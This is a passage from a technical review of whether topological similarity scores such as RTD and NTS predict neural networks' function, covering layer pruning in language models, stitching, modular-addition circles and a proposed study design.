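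RTD is much better at these tests than at predicting differences between seeds, at least for graphs and images. With augmentation, it matches or beats CKA in all nine graph settings, with a median of 0.98 against 0.75. With random labels, its median on graphs is 0.84, against 0.55 for CKA. The contrast is clearest for GraphSAGE on Flickr, where RTD separates the augmentation groups perfectly but has a correlation of −0.14 with differences in output between seeds. We would expect this pattern from a score precise enough to detect large differences but not small ones.

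These tests are also relevant to function, because Klabunde and colleagues checked that the groups of networks they kept behaved differently. For instance, networks that had learned to rely on the dots lost accuracy when the dots no longer matched the classes. But a score can pass by separating the groups without predicting how differently any two networks behave.

BERT is an exception, with RTD close to chance on all three group tests. RTD also barely recovers the order of BERT's layers, scoring 0.39 while CKA and Jaccard both score 0.96. Preprocessing may be partly responsible, as it was for Wang and Hu's low NTS values, because Klabunde and colleagues don't list standardising the neurons as a step for RTD. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because CKA is also sensitive to neurons with large activations and does much better.

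Klabunde and colleagues conclude that scores based on alignment, similarity tables and neighbourhoods seem to "overall perform better than CCA-, topology- and descriptive statistics-based measures", where CCA is canonical correlation analysis. They add that the weaker groups may still be useful for specific purposes, and that "there is no single measure that outperforms the others across all tests". CKA, for example, ranks first for language but eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs.

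This conclusion about topology rests on only two scores, RTD and IMD. Only RTD is paired, and it does better on most of the group tests in the table. The benchmark gives good reason not to use IMD to predict behaviour, but whether RTD can predict it depends on the size of the differences and the type of network.

### Larger networks and several layers

The results in Khandait and Gerken's tables vary widely from one network to the next. RTD's correlation with disagreement is 0.36 for ViT-B/32 but −0.23 for ViT-L/32, a larger version of the same vision transformer. For ResNet101, RTD's correlation is 0.33 with disagreement but −0.20 with the difference in accuracy. With ten networks per setting, much of this variation could be chance.

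They propose comparing several layers at once. They turn each layer's similarity table into a table of probabilities for a walker that jumps from input to input. Multiplying the tables for several layers gives the probabilities for a walker that takes one jump in each layer. They then compare the combined tables of two networks using CKA or distance correlation, a related score based on pairwise distances.

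For SmolLM2 on SST-2, the distance-correlation version has a correlation of 0.74 with the divergence of the class probabilities, compared with 0.57 for ordinary distance correlation, 0.52 for CKA and 0.27 for RTD. For the difference in accuracy between BERT networks, the CKA version has a correlation of 0.43, compared with −0.06 for ordinary CKA and 0.05 for RTD. But for the divergence between BERT networks, the CKA version has a lower correlation than ordinary CKA (0.40 against 0.48).

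The choice of layers makes these gains less convincing. Khandait and Gerken use five layers spread across BERT to predict differences in accuracy, but only the last two to predict differences in output, and for vision networks they choose different layers for different architectures. If they picked the layers after seeing which ones worked, the results would overstate how well the method predicts these differences on new networks. Still, a gain from 0.57 to 0.74 is large enough to justify testing RTD on several layers too.

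They also tried a version that stays within one layer but lets the walker take two jumps, so that it responds to larger-scale structure, which they compare with what topological scores do. The change had little effect. CKA's correlation with the difference in accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.38 for ResNet18, and its correlation with the divergence fell from 0.48 to 0.39 for BERT. This is only weak evidence against using several scales, because the final score gives two-thirds of its weight to the single-jump version.

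Finally, Khandait and Gerken returned to the hardest test from Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, which checks whether a score predicts differences in networks' accuracy on unusual inputs, such as sentences that depend on antonyms or numbers. The networks are medium-sized BERT models that differ in their seeds for both pretraining and fine-tuning. The multi-layer version of CKA reached a rank correlation of 0.41 on antonyms and 0.20 on numbers, compared with 0.23 and 0.12 for ordinary CKA. The comparison again included no topological score. Networks that agree on familiar inputs can behave quite differently on unfamiliar ones, so testing RTD this way would be more useful than another comparison on the data the networks were trained for.

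## Do topological scores predict stitching, transfer or the effect of removing layers?

The main experiments on RTD, IMD and NTS compare these scores with disagreement, accuracy and differences in training. They omit the most direct test, which would compare the scores with stitching penalties, transfer accuracy or shared probe accuracy across many pairs of networks. The nearest substitute comes from two research teams that used a topological score to decide which layers to remove from a language model, then measured how much performance the model lost.

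### Removing layers is a kind of stitching

Suppose we delete layers l + 1 to m from network B. Layer m + 1 then receives the output of layer l, so the shortened network is B stitched to itself with the identity map, which passes activations on unchanged. The stitching penalty is

$$E(B_{>m}\circ B_{\le l})-E(B)$$

Transformers often survive this because each layer adds an update to its input instead of replacing it. If $x_l$ is the output of layer l and $u_l$ is the update that layer l adds, then

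$$x_m=x_l+u_{l+1}+\dots+u_m$$

Deleting the layers removes their updates, which does little harm if the updates are small or if later layers make little use of them.

Deleting layers can't succeed by hacking, because it involves no trained stitching map. It is also a stricter test than affine stitching, because the identity is an affine map and the best affine map across the same gap would do at least as well. A small loss after deletion therefore guarantees a small affine stitching penalty, but the penalty can also be small when the loss is large.

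Topological scores can miss changes that matter when a layer is removed. Suppose a layer only swaps the values of two neurons. Its input activations are (1, 0) and (2, 0) for two pictures of cats and (1, 4) and (2, 4) for two of trucks, so it outputs (0, 1) and (0, 2) for the cats and (4, 1) and (4, 2) for the trucks. The next layer labels a picture "truck" if the first neuron is above 3. If the swapping layer is removed, the first neuron is 1 or 2 for every picture, so the network labels all four as cats. RTD, NTS and CKA still rate the layer's input and output as identical. The angle between a picture's activations before and after the layer would reveal the change, because it depends on the coordinates. Trained transformers probably have few layers that rearrange neurons this drastically, but coordinate-based measures have a built-in advantage at predicting the effect of removing a layer.

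### Following loops through a language model

In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) studied four open language models with 32 layers each: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They ran text prompts through each model and recorded the last token's activations at every layer, so each layer has one point per prompt. Within each layer, they linked every point to its four nearest neighbours and filled in the triangles and tetrahedra.

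They then followed the loops from layer to layer with zigzag persistence. Ordinary persistent homology only adds links as the threshold grows, but zigzag persistence also allows links to disappear, so it can track a shape that changes with depth. Between each layer and the next, the method inserts a shape made of the links and triangles that both layers share. A loop survives the step if it continues through this shared shape.

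The resulting score, inter-layer persistence, is the fraction of one layer's loops that survive all the way to another layer. If layer 20 has 1,000 loops and 600 of them last until layer 22, its persistence to layer 22 is 0.6. To get one number per layer, Gardinazzi and colleagues average over all the other layers:

$$\bar Z(\ell)=\frac{\sum_{\ell'\neq\ell}|\ell-\ell'|^{\alpha}\,Z(\ell,\ell')}{\sum_{\ell'\neq\ell}|\ell-\ell'|^{\alpha}}$$

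A negative α gives more weight to nearby layers, and a positive α to distant ones. In a talk also titled *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Biagetti, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2024) called the score "persistent similarity" and weighted all layers equally.

Most of these loops probably have little to do with the overall shape of the data. With 500 prompts and four neighbours each, the graph has at least 1,000 links, while a tree connecting all the prompts needs only 499. The other 501 or more links each close a cycle, whatever the activations look like, although triangles fill some of these cycles. Whether the unfilled cycles survive depends largely on whether prompts keep the same neighbours. Inter-layer persistence may therefore be closer to Jaccard similarity, which measures the overlap of neighbours, than its topological definition suggests.

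### Which layers can go?

When inter-layer persistence gives more weight to nearby layers, it rises through the first half of the model, levels off, and drops in the last few layers. Gardinazzi and colleagues removed every layer whose persistence was within 10% of the maximum, which was 8 to 11 layers. They compared this with removing the same number of layers using two existing criteria, angular distance and Block Influence, which both measure how much a layer changes the direction of its input. These two criteria chose the same layers as each other in every model.

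Each cell in the last three columns gives the percentage of correct answers for the full model, the model cut by persistence, and the model cut by angle.

| Model | Layers cut by persistence | Layers cut by angle | MMLU (exam questions) | HellaSwag (sentence endings) | WinoGrande (pronouns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20–27 | 21–28 | 45.7, 37.4, 44.0 | 58.5, 44.7, 42.8 | 74.4, 68.7, 67.7 |
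| Llama 3 | 20–28 | 20–28 | 65.1, 53.4, 53.4 | 61.4, 41.6, 41.6 | 77.1, 70.0, 70.0 |
| Mistral | 20–29 | 19–28 | 62.4, 53.2, 38.2 | 62.8, 36.7, 34.5 | 77.4, 66.5, 63.8 |
| Pythia | 19–29 | 18–28 | – | 49.7, 31.4, 35.0 | 63.3, 55.7, 58.1 |

The losses are substantial. HellaSwag offers four possible endings, so guessing gives 25%. Mistral scored 38 points above guessing before the layers were removed and only 12 points above it afterwards. High persistence therefore means, at most, that a layer is redundant in a loose sense.

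Persistence and angular distance nearly tied. Gardinazzi and colleagues report three further benchmarks, and across all six, persistence gave the better result in 8 of the 15 cases where the two criteria chose different layers. But their choices never differed by more than one layer at each end of the block, so the experiment provides little evidence about which is better.

Even so, that single layer sometimes made a large difference. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Mistral scored 62.3% without layers 20–29 and 30.6% without layers 19–28. Persistence chose the better block to remove from Mistral, but Llama 2 scored 38.4% with persistence's choice and 52.8% with that of the angular criteria. On MMLU, its Chinese counterpart CMMLU, and CommonsenseQA, removing the block that started one layer later always gave the better result, but neither persistence nor the angular criteria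 chose that block in both models.

A rule that doesn't use activations would have done about as well. Removing the required number of layers starting at layer 20 gives exactly the blocks selected by persistence for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, and is off by one layer for Pythia. In these models, the score is therefore useful for deciding how many layers to remove, but otherwise adds almost nothing to a layer's depth.

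Gardinazzi and colleagues also chose their criterion after seeing which layers they could remove with little loss of accuracy. They had already removed blocks of five neighbouring layers from different depths and tested each shortened model. Removing early layers left accuracy on WinoGrande near chance. Accuracy rose to almost its full value when the removed block came after the middle, stayed roughly level for later blocks, and fell again for blocks near the end. The researchers then based the pruning rule on the level stretch of the persistence curve because it covered the layers whose removal did little damage. With a different α, the rule would have favoured other layers, since the curve for long-lived loops peaks in the middle of the model. The pruning results therefore don't show that persistence can predict in advance which layers are removable.

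Among published experiments, the five-layer experiment comes closest to providing the missing correlation, because it measures functional loss at many depths. But Gardinazzi and colleagues plot the results without calculating a correlation with persistence. They also report an exception in Llama 3 and Mistral, where accuracy already drops when the removed block includes the last two or three layers of the level stretch, even though those layers have high persistence. The drop is most visible on MMLU.

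They also observe that the better models have lower peaks in the persistence of long-lived loops, with Mistral lowest and Pythia highest. However, Pythia was the weakest model before they removed anything, and four models are too few to establish a relationship.

### Larger cuts in vision-language models

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Aware Layer Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models*, applied the same idea to models that process images or video as well as text. They treated each token as a point, linked it to its 15 nearest neighbours, and followed both clusters and loops through the layers. They removed 50% of the language component in LLaVA-NeXT (8 billion parameters) and 60% in VideoLLaMA2 (7 billion).

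They report that their method kept 91.6% of LLaVA-NeXT's performance and 96.7% of VideoLLaMA2's, compared with 90.9% and 95.0% for TAMP, the next-best method. LLM-Streamline is a more informative comparison because it also removes whole layers but chooses them by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between activations.

The published averages don't all match the benchmark scores behind them. Dividing each benchmark score by the full model's score and averaging the results reproduces TAMP's figures but not the others:

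| Method | LLaVA-NeXT, published | LLaVA-NeXT, recalculated | VideoLLaMA2, published | VideoLLaMA2, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topological | 91.6% | 94.7% | 96.7% | 98.2% |
| LLM-Streamline | 87.4% | 89.3% | 86.5% | 94.6% |
| TAMP | 90.9% | 90.9% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The topological method still ranks first after this correction, but its lead over LLM-Streamline on VideoLLaMA2 shrinks from about 10 points to less than 4.

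Zheng and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately, which should show how much the topology contributes. Uniform pruning, which ignores differences between layers, kept 86.0% of LLaVA-NeXT's performance. Scoring each layer's topology separately raised this to 87.5%, tracking loops across layers raised it to 89.8%, and the full method reached 91.6%. But the more accurate versions were slower, taking 54.8 to 60.3 milliseconds per input. They attribute part of this delay to the topological calculations, but also state that these calculations are done in advance and add no time when the model runs. The slower versions may have kept more of the model, which would explain at least some of their better performance.

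The size of the cuts is another reason for caution. When Gardinazzi and colleagues removed 28% of Llama 3's layers, the model lost about a third of its HellaSwag accuracy. Removing half of a similar-sized model while keeping about 95% of its performance would be a large improvement. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap, but an independent replication would be more useful here than another benchmark.

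These results give some support for using topology to guide pruning, but little for using it to predict stitching penalties. Pruning only requires finding one good set of layers, while prediction also requires estimating how much damage the bad choices would do.

### Topology in the inputs

*Do Neural Networks Trained with Topological Features Learn Different Internal Representations?* measures stitching, but the topology is in the networks' inputs. The researchers compared networks trained on pictures with networks trained on persistence images, which record the pieces and holes that appear and disappear as a picture's pixels are added in order of brightness. They didn't compute a topological score between activations.

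The topology of a picture and the topology of a network's activations can be unrelated. A handwritten 1 has no holes, a 0 has one and an 8 has two. A network could record the number of holes with a single neuron that takes the values 0, 1 and 2. Its activations would then form three clusters on a line, without any loops. So even if networks trained on ordinary pictures learn to count holes, that wouldn't show whether RTD or NTS predicts how well they can be stitched together.

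The researchers think such learning is one possible reason the two groups can sometimes be stitched together. The other is that persistence images contain some non-topological information, which both groups could use.

The second dataset consisted of photographs of banded, bubbly and veined textures. Surprisingly, at the fourth layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, lower layers trained on persistence images worked better when joined to upper layers trained on raw images than to upper layers from another persistence-image network. The networks trained on raw images were more accurate to begin with, so their upper layers may have been better.

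Computing NTS or RTD for the same pairs would make this a direct test, though a very small one, since the study used four pairs for each mixed combination and three for each matched one. The researchers also trained the stitching maps on the task, so some of the good stitches may not reflect similar representations.

### Fine-tuning is not a transfer test

Barannikov and colleagues describe fine-tuning a ResNet-20 from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 as transfer learning, but they used RTD only to measure how much that one network's representations changed.

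A transfer test would compare how well several networks do on the new task. The distance moved doesn't measure this, because a network might change a lot when its original features were poor, or just because the learning rate was high.

RTD correlated closely with disagreement during this run, but that shows only that it tracked the network's progress. To predict transfer, a score computed before fine-tuning would have to forecast accuracy afterwards.

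### Is the break at the pooling layer functional?

Wang and Hu call the break at the final pooling layer a functional shift. They didn't test it with stitching, but the result for affine stitches follows from simple algebra.

The last convolutional layer produces 64 channels at every position in the image. Pooling replaces each channel with its average over all positions, and a linear classifier takes the 64 averages as input. Averaging is linear, so an affine map can turn the layer below pooling into the pooled layer exactly. In the other direction, an affine map can copy each average to every position. Pooling these copies returns the original averages, so the classifier's output doesn't change. Within one network, the stitching penalty across the break is therefore zero in both directions.

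The same argument applies to two different networks. If an affine map joins A's pooled layer to B's classifier, another affine map from A's layer below pooling can give the same result. The topological scores therefore show their sharpest break at pooling, where the operation changes but affine stitching guarantees that nothing useful is lost. CKA shows no such break, so it is the better guide to function here.

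In the part of Wang and Hu's heatmaps below the pooling layer, the SRTD-lite distance to layer 8 is sometimes smaller from layer 1 than from layer 4. If SRTD-lite predicted stitching, layer 1 should replace layer 8 better than layer 4 does. This seems unlikely, because layer 1 would have to make up for seven missing layers and layer 4 for only four. NTS and CKA both fall steadily as layers get further apart, which is compatible with what stitching experiments usually find. Wang and Hu attribute SRTD-lite's irregular pattern to its lack of a fixed scale and its 0.9-quantile normalisation. If they are right, RTD and RTD-lite have the same problem.

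### Family resemblance among language models

Wang and Hu also compared 17 language models, using their last-token activations for 1,000 question-and-answer pairs. They took the texts from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which contains toxic and harmless statements.

The first test compared the layers of each model with one another. In NTS heatmaps, models from the same family had similar patterns, whether the family was Qwen, InternLM, Baichuan or Llama. With CKA, only the InternLM models showed a clear family pattern. In the Llama models, for example, almost every pair of layers had a CKA close to the maximum.

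Wang and Hu then compared different models at the sixth layer, which they chose because it separated the models best. CKA was above 0.8 for most pairs that didn't include a Llama model, even when the models came from different families, while NTS values were more spread out. The results would presumably be less clear at other layers.

The greater spread of NTS scores is useful only if it reflects meaningful differences between models. Here it partly reflects ancestry, which could help someone find out whether one model derives from another, but it may not reflect function. The same probe might work on two models from different families, and then CKA's high values would be correct and the lower NTS values misleading.

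A distilled model in the comparison illustrates the difficulty. Its developers made it by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further on text written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model is quite unlike the Qwen2.5 family by CKA but similar to it by NTS-E. Wang and Hu count this in favour of NTS-E because the model is known to derive from that family.

Either NTS-E or CKA could be the better guide to function here. The extra training was meant to make the model reason differently, so NTS-E, which hardly changes, may fail to detect that difference. Alternatively, the training may have enlarged a few directions that the later layers barely use. CKA would then fall sharply even though a stitch or shared probe would still work, and the small change in NTS-E would also reflect function accurately.

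A shared probe could help decide between these explanations. TruthfulQA already labels answers as true or false, and ToxiGen labels statements as toxic or harmless. One could train a probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fit an affine map from the distilled model without using the labels, and see whether the probe still works. Repeating this for all 136 pairs of the 17 models would give a reasonable first estimate of how well NTS and CKA predict shared probe accuracy. Wang and Hu describe NTS as capturing a "conserved functional hierarchy", but they report no such test.

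### Training networks to match a shape

An experiment that forces networks' topology to match could test whether topological agreement makes them functionally compatible, which correlations can't show. RTD and SRTD are suitable for this because training can adjust a network to reduce them. NTS is unsuitable because it depends on ranks, which usually stay the same when the weights change slightly.

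Wang and Hu used these scores to train autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The training objective added the topological difference between the original data and a 16-number code to the usual reconstruction error. They then measured how well the code preserved the original distances. They also measured triplet accuracy, which is how often the code agrees with the original about which of two inputs is closer to a third. On COIL-20, a set of photographs of objects from different angles, the results were:

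| Added to the objective | Correlation of distances | Triplet accuracy | RTD from the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.857 | 0.840 | 6.13 |
| RTD | 0.942 | 0.893 | 1.28 |
| SRTD | 0.948 | 0.899 | 1.21 |
| RTD-lite | 0.904 | 0.855 | 0.99 |
| SRTD-lite | 0.930 | 0.882 | 1.00 |

The intervention clearly changes the shape of the code, cutting RTD by about 80% or more. RTD-lite gives the lowest RTD in the table but preserves distances worst of the four topological objectives. This is only a hint that closer topological agreement doesn't always mean better-preserved distances, because the differences in RTD among those four are small compared with their reported uncertainty.

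None of these measures tests how useful the code is. Wang and Hu don't report whether a classifier recognises the objects more accurately from the topologically trained code. They also compare a network's code with its own input, while stitching involves two separately trained networks. To test whether topology affects stitching, one could train a classifier to reduce its RTD from another classifier while it learns its usual task, then check whether the stitching penalty falls. A control group should be trained to increase CKA instead, because matching almost any detailed property of another network's activations would probably make the two easier to stitch.

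## Does matching topology mean that two networks share interpretable structure?

Even if a topological score predicted stitching perfectly, two networks that it rated as similar could still reach their answers in different ways. Showing that they share interpretable structure would require evidence that both represent the same named variable, lay it out in the same shape, and use it in their later layers, and topology is direct evidence only about the shape.

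Modular addition is a good test case because researchers have studied in detail how neural networks do it. The task is to add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as on a clock face. If the divisor is 59, then 40 + 30 gives 11.

### A circle of remainders

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on this task. Each number from 0 to 58 enters the network as an embedding, a learned list of coordinates. In many of the trained networks, the embeddings form circles. In the plane of one such circle, the number a sits at

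$$E_a=(\cos w_k a,\ \sin w_k a),\qquad w_k=2\pi k/59$$

The frequency k sets the order of the numbers around the circle. If k is 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours, and if k is 17, each number is 17 places further round than the one before. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

A single circle of this kind produces one long loop bar, as the ring of twelve points did. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) reports that the longest loop bar in a small network's embeddings grows from about 0.08 to around 0.3 at grokking, when a network that had only memorised its training examples begins to solve new ones.

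The bar doesn't identify the variable that the loop represents, because shuffling the 59 numbers among the 59 positions leaves the barcode unchanged. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) therefore also measures the correlation between each number's angle on the loop and its true value, which approaches 1 at grokking. Without a check like this, we can't even be sure which task the network was trained on. Multiplying nonzero remainders modulo a prime amounts to adding their logarithms, so a network trained to multiply could arrange the 58 nonzero remainders on a circle in order of their logarithms. Its barcode would be almost identical to that of a network trained to add.

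Networks can also solve the task without circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had embeddings circular enough to pass their test, and the share was between 6% and 12% for deeper ones. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

### Identical circles that can't be stitched

Suppose network A has one circle with frequency 3, and network B has one circle with frequency 17. Both encode the same variable in the same shape, and their barcodes are identical. But waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so the best affine map from A's embeddings to B's sends all 59 numbers to the centre of B's circle, and CKA between the two networks is exactly 0.

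Yet the networks differ only in how they label their inputs. B places each number a where A places the remainder of 45a, so relabelling the inputs would make the two networks the same. An unpaired score detects this shared mechanism but wrongly predicts that a stitch would work, while CKA correctly predicts that the stitch fails but misses the shared mechanism. Real networks learn several frequencies each, so a stitch at this layer would presumably work only as far as their frequencies overlap.

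### One algorithm or two?

Zhong and colleagues argued that networks with circular embeddings can add in two ways. The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, which gives a point at angle $w_k(a+b)$ on the circle. This requires multiplying coordinates of the two embeddings, which a transformer's attention mechanism can do. The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint of the two embeddings:

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\,\Bigl(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Bigr)$$

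All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to work out which line the midpoint is on. Absolute values are enough for that, and ordinary layers compute them easily. The two algorithms give each candidate answer c these scores:

$$\text{clock: }\cos w_k(a+b-c)\qquad\text{pizza: }\bigl|\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\bigr|\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor in the pizza score is a weakness. On an ordinary clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums differ. Networks compensate by combining several circles.

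In a transformer with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the output scores, and the clock formula about 75%. In a transformer with learnable attention, the correct answer's score depended much less on a − b, which suggested that the network used the clock method.

The embeddings form circles in both the clock and the pizza, so topology can't distinguish the two algorithms at that stage. It should distinguish them one step later, where the clock produces a circle and the pizza a filled disc. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, using the two transformers and two networks without attention. MLP-Add adds the two embeddings, and MLP-Concat places them side by side. The researchers grouped the neurons by frequency and computed the persistent homology of each group over all 3,481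 pairs of inputs.

| Network | Expected shape in the first layer after the inputs meet | Usual shape found | Clusters, loops, voids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant attention ("pizza") | disc | disc | 1, 0, 0 |
| Learnable attention ("clock") | circle | disc | 1, 0, 0 |
| MLP-Add | disc | disc | 1, 0, 0 |
| MLP-Concat | torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) | torus | 1, 2, 1 |

Even the clock network that Zhong and colleagues published contained a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as originally described, doesn't arise in practice and that the two transformers implement the same algorithm.

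The barcodes alone would be weak evidence for this because any solid blob, like a disc, has no holes. Two networks with nothing in common could therefore both produce the barcode of a disc. The geometry is stronger evidence. The researchers prove that if each neuron responds to a wave in a plus a wave in b, the group of neurons must form the pizza's disc when the two waves have the same phase and a torus when the phases are independent. Across hundreds of trained networks, the phases were close to equal in both transformers and in MLP-Add, but not in MLP-Concat.

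I'd put the conclusion slightly more cautiously than they do.

The two transformers still differ in gradient symmetricity, which measures how similarly the output responds to small changes in each input. Their distributions are 0.78 apart, where 0 means identical, and that is not much less than the 0.97 between the learnable-attention transformer and MLP-Add. Some neurons in the learnable-attention networks also respond directly to a + b, as a clock would require. "Nearly the same" fits this evidence better than "the same". *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites work that unifies clock and pizza but still describes them as separate solutions.

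Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count MLP-Concat as the same algorithm too, because all four networks turn a torus of input pairs into a circle of sums, and the disc is a linear projection of the torus. If they are right, two networks can have different barcodes and still share an algorithm. But although an affine map turns the torus into the disc exactly, the best affine map back recovers only half of the torus's variance. Whether networks with these two shapes count as using one algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is.

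### Recognising layers and brain areas

Outside such small tasks, nobody knows in advance which shape to expect. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, instead asked whether topology is enough to recognise a layer. They trained ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier from different seeds and recorded each layer's responses to 62 images. They held out one copy and matched each of its layers to the layer that was most similar on average across the other nine copies.

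Ordinary RSA compares representations using the full table of distances between images. The topological version sets every distance below a lower threshold to 0 and every distance above an upper threshold to 1, with a gradual transition in between. When the thresholds are close together, the table shows little more than which images are neighbours.

The topological and geometric versions identified layers about equally well with little or no noise added to the distances, but the geometric versions did better at noise levels of 0.2 and above. In brain scans of 24 people, the two versions didn't differ significantly at identifying visual areas (p = 0.43). Lin and Kriegeskorte conclude that topology retains most of the information that distinguishes one layer from another, but that it shouldn't replace geometry in general.

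This is good evidence that copies of a network share neighbourhood relations at matching depths. It doesn't show what those relations encode, which we don't need to know to recognise a layer. Similarly, RTD could separate networks trained on different shortcuts without identifying the shortcuts.

Brown and Farivar (2025), in *The topology of representational geometry*, object that thresholded distances aren't a true topological descriptor, and they add persistent homology to RSA. In their motivating example, a torus is flattened into a ring, which removes one of its two loops. RSA still rates the two shapes as almost identical, because the distances among 1,000 points on the torus have a rank correlation of 0.986 with the distances after flattening. They argue that such a difference in topology implies distinct mechanisms. The modular-addition networks cast doubt on this, because in those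 networks a torus and its projection may both belong to one algorithm.

Brown and Farivar then compared how the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, responds to 92 images in humans and monkeys. Earlier work with RSA had found the two species' responses similar, but the barcodes differed significantly in both clusters and loops (p < 0.001). But the human data came from brain scans and the monkey data from electrodes, so some of the difference could come from the measurements. The loops are also hard to interpret. Brown and Farivar suggest that the monkey loop follows a gradual change in object category, while the human loop probably just reflects sparse links between a cluster of animate things and a cluster of inanimate ones.

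### Unused loops and hidden circles

A network can contain a loop that contributes little to its output. In the constant-attention network, Zhong and colleagues found three main circles and three "accompanying" ones, which they think formed early in training and later lost most of their role. The main circles alone give 99.7% accuracy and the accompanying ones alone give 16.7%, although both kinds have the same topology. The accompanying circles may still contribute more than these figures suggest, because elsewhere the paper reports 91.4% accuracy with only three circles and 100% with all six. Removing the accompanying circles could therefore lower accuracy by anywhere from 0.3 to 8.6 percentage points.

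Later layers may also not use a loop for the calculation it seems suited to. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months in a circle, but it computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for other sums, rather than by moving around the circle. It then converts 14 to February. Finding a loop of months in two language models therefore wouldn't show that either one uses it for modular arithmetic.

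Conversely, a barcode can fail to show the shape of a mechanism that two networks share. An unrelated coordinate with a large spread can hide the shape, as in the padded network, and so can combining several useful circles. The main circles in the constant-attention network have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Suppose that all three have radius 1 and that we compute one barcode from their six coordinates. The nearest neighbours of each number are then the numbers 4, 20 and 24 away from it. Between thresholds 1.52 and 1.83, the links and filled triangles form a torus, with two loops and a void. A network with a single frequency would give one loop, even if it added in the same way. Separating the neurons by frequency first solves this problem, but we would need to suspect already that the network uses frequencies.

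### Moving an activation along the loop

We can test whether later layers use a loop by moving an activation one step along it, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the answer changes by the corresponding amount. In modular addition, this means rotating the embedding of $a$ by the angle $w_k$, so that it lands where the embedding of $a + 1$ would be. If the later layers use the circle, the answer should go up by one.

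All the circles a network uses have to be rotated together to shift its answer as expected. In a clock network with frequencies 17, 3 and 44 that weights its three circles equally, rotating every circle by its own step raises the answer by one. Rotating only the first circle makes the highest-scoring answer 20 too low, because that answer best fits the three circles combined. A researcher who expected an increase of one might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the first circle.

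The test also needs controls, since any large enough change to an activation can alter the output. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) describes suitable controls for the ring of weekdays in language models. The design moves an activation up to half a weekday along the ring, or the same distance in a random direction or a chosen direction off the ring, and compares how these moves change the hour of day that the model predicts.

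A path between activations should follow the curve they lie on. On a seven-day ring of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is about 0.22 from the centre, far from the activations for any day. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that straight-line moves pushed a model's predictions away from the intended distribution, while moves along the curve kept them much closer to it.

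A negative result at one layer isn't conclusive, though. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), moving activations along a curve of years changed the release dates that a model gave for songs, films and books. The size of the effect and the best layer depended heavily on the target year. Another circle may carry the same information, so it helps to also delete the loop and measure how much accuracy drops.

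One can compare two networks by running the test on both, following each network's own order around its loop. If both networks' answers move as expected and the controls have little effect, both use the same variable in the same shape. They may still compute with it differently, because an ideal clock and an ideal pizza would both pass. A further test can distinguish them, such as keeping only one circle and checking which sums fail. When Zhong and colleagues did this, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, while the learnable-attention network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b at all.

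## What study would settle whether topology predicts function?

Researchers could settle the question by computing topological scores and stitching penalties for every pair among 100 networks of the same kind, then testing whether the scores improve on CKA's predictions of the penalties for networks left out of the fitting. Repeating the test on smaller sets of networks with other architectures, training data and objectives would show how widely the answer holds.

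### The networks

CIFAR-100 is a convenient dataset because its images are small and its labels come at two levels. The public models from Klabunde and colleagues supply many of the networks:

| Set | Networks | Still to train | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 100 ResNet18s that differ only in their random seed | 90 | 4,950 |
| Training | 60 ResNet18s with different labels, shortcuts, image noise or objectives | 10 | 1,770 |
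| Architectures | Ten each of ResNet18, ResNet34, ResNet101, VGG11 and VGG19 | 0 | 1,225 |
| Language | 25 BERT models, each from a different pretrained version | 25 (fine-tuning only) | 300 |

All the public networks learned from labels, so the ten new ones in the training set should learn without labels. Those ten also need a linear classifier on top to serve as the receiving network in a stitch. The architecture set omits the benchmark's vision transformers because they started from pretrained weights, which gives them an additional reason to resemble each other.

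Researchers should calculate correlations within each set and never across all four, because a score could otherwise appear to predict function just by distinguishing BERT from a ResNet.

### Why 100 networks?

Suppose the true correlation between a score and the stitching penalty is 0.3. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, a study needs

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(0.3)}\right)^2+3\approx 85$$

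independent pairs. Rank correlations are slightly noisier, which raises the number to about 90. If no network may appear in two pairs, 85 pairs require 170 networks. This is wasteful, because 170 networks form 14,365 pairs and the study would use only 85 of them.

Reusing networks is more efficient, but pairs that share a network aren't independent. Let g be the share of the variation in the score that comes from networks that are unusually similar or dissimilar to every partner, and h the corresponding share for the penalty. If m networks form N pairs, those pairs are worth roughly

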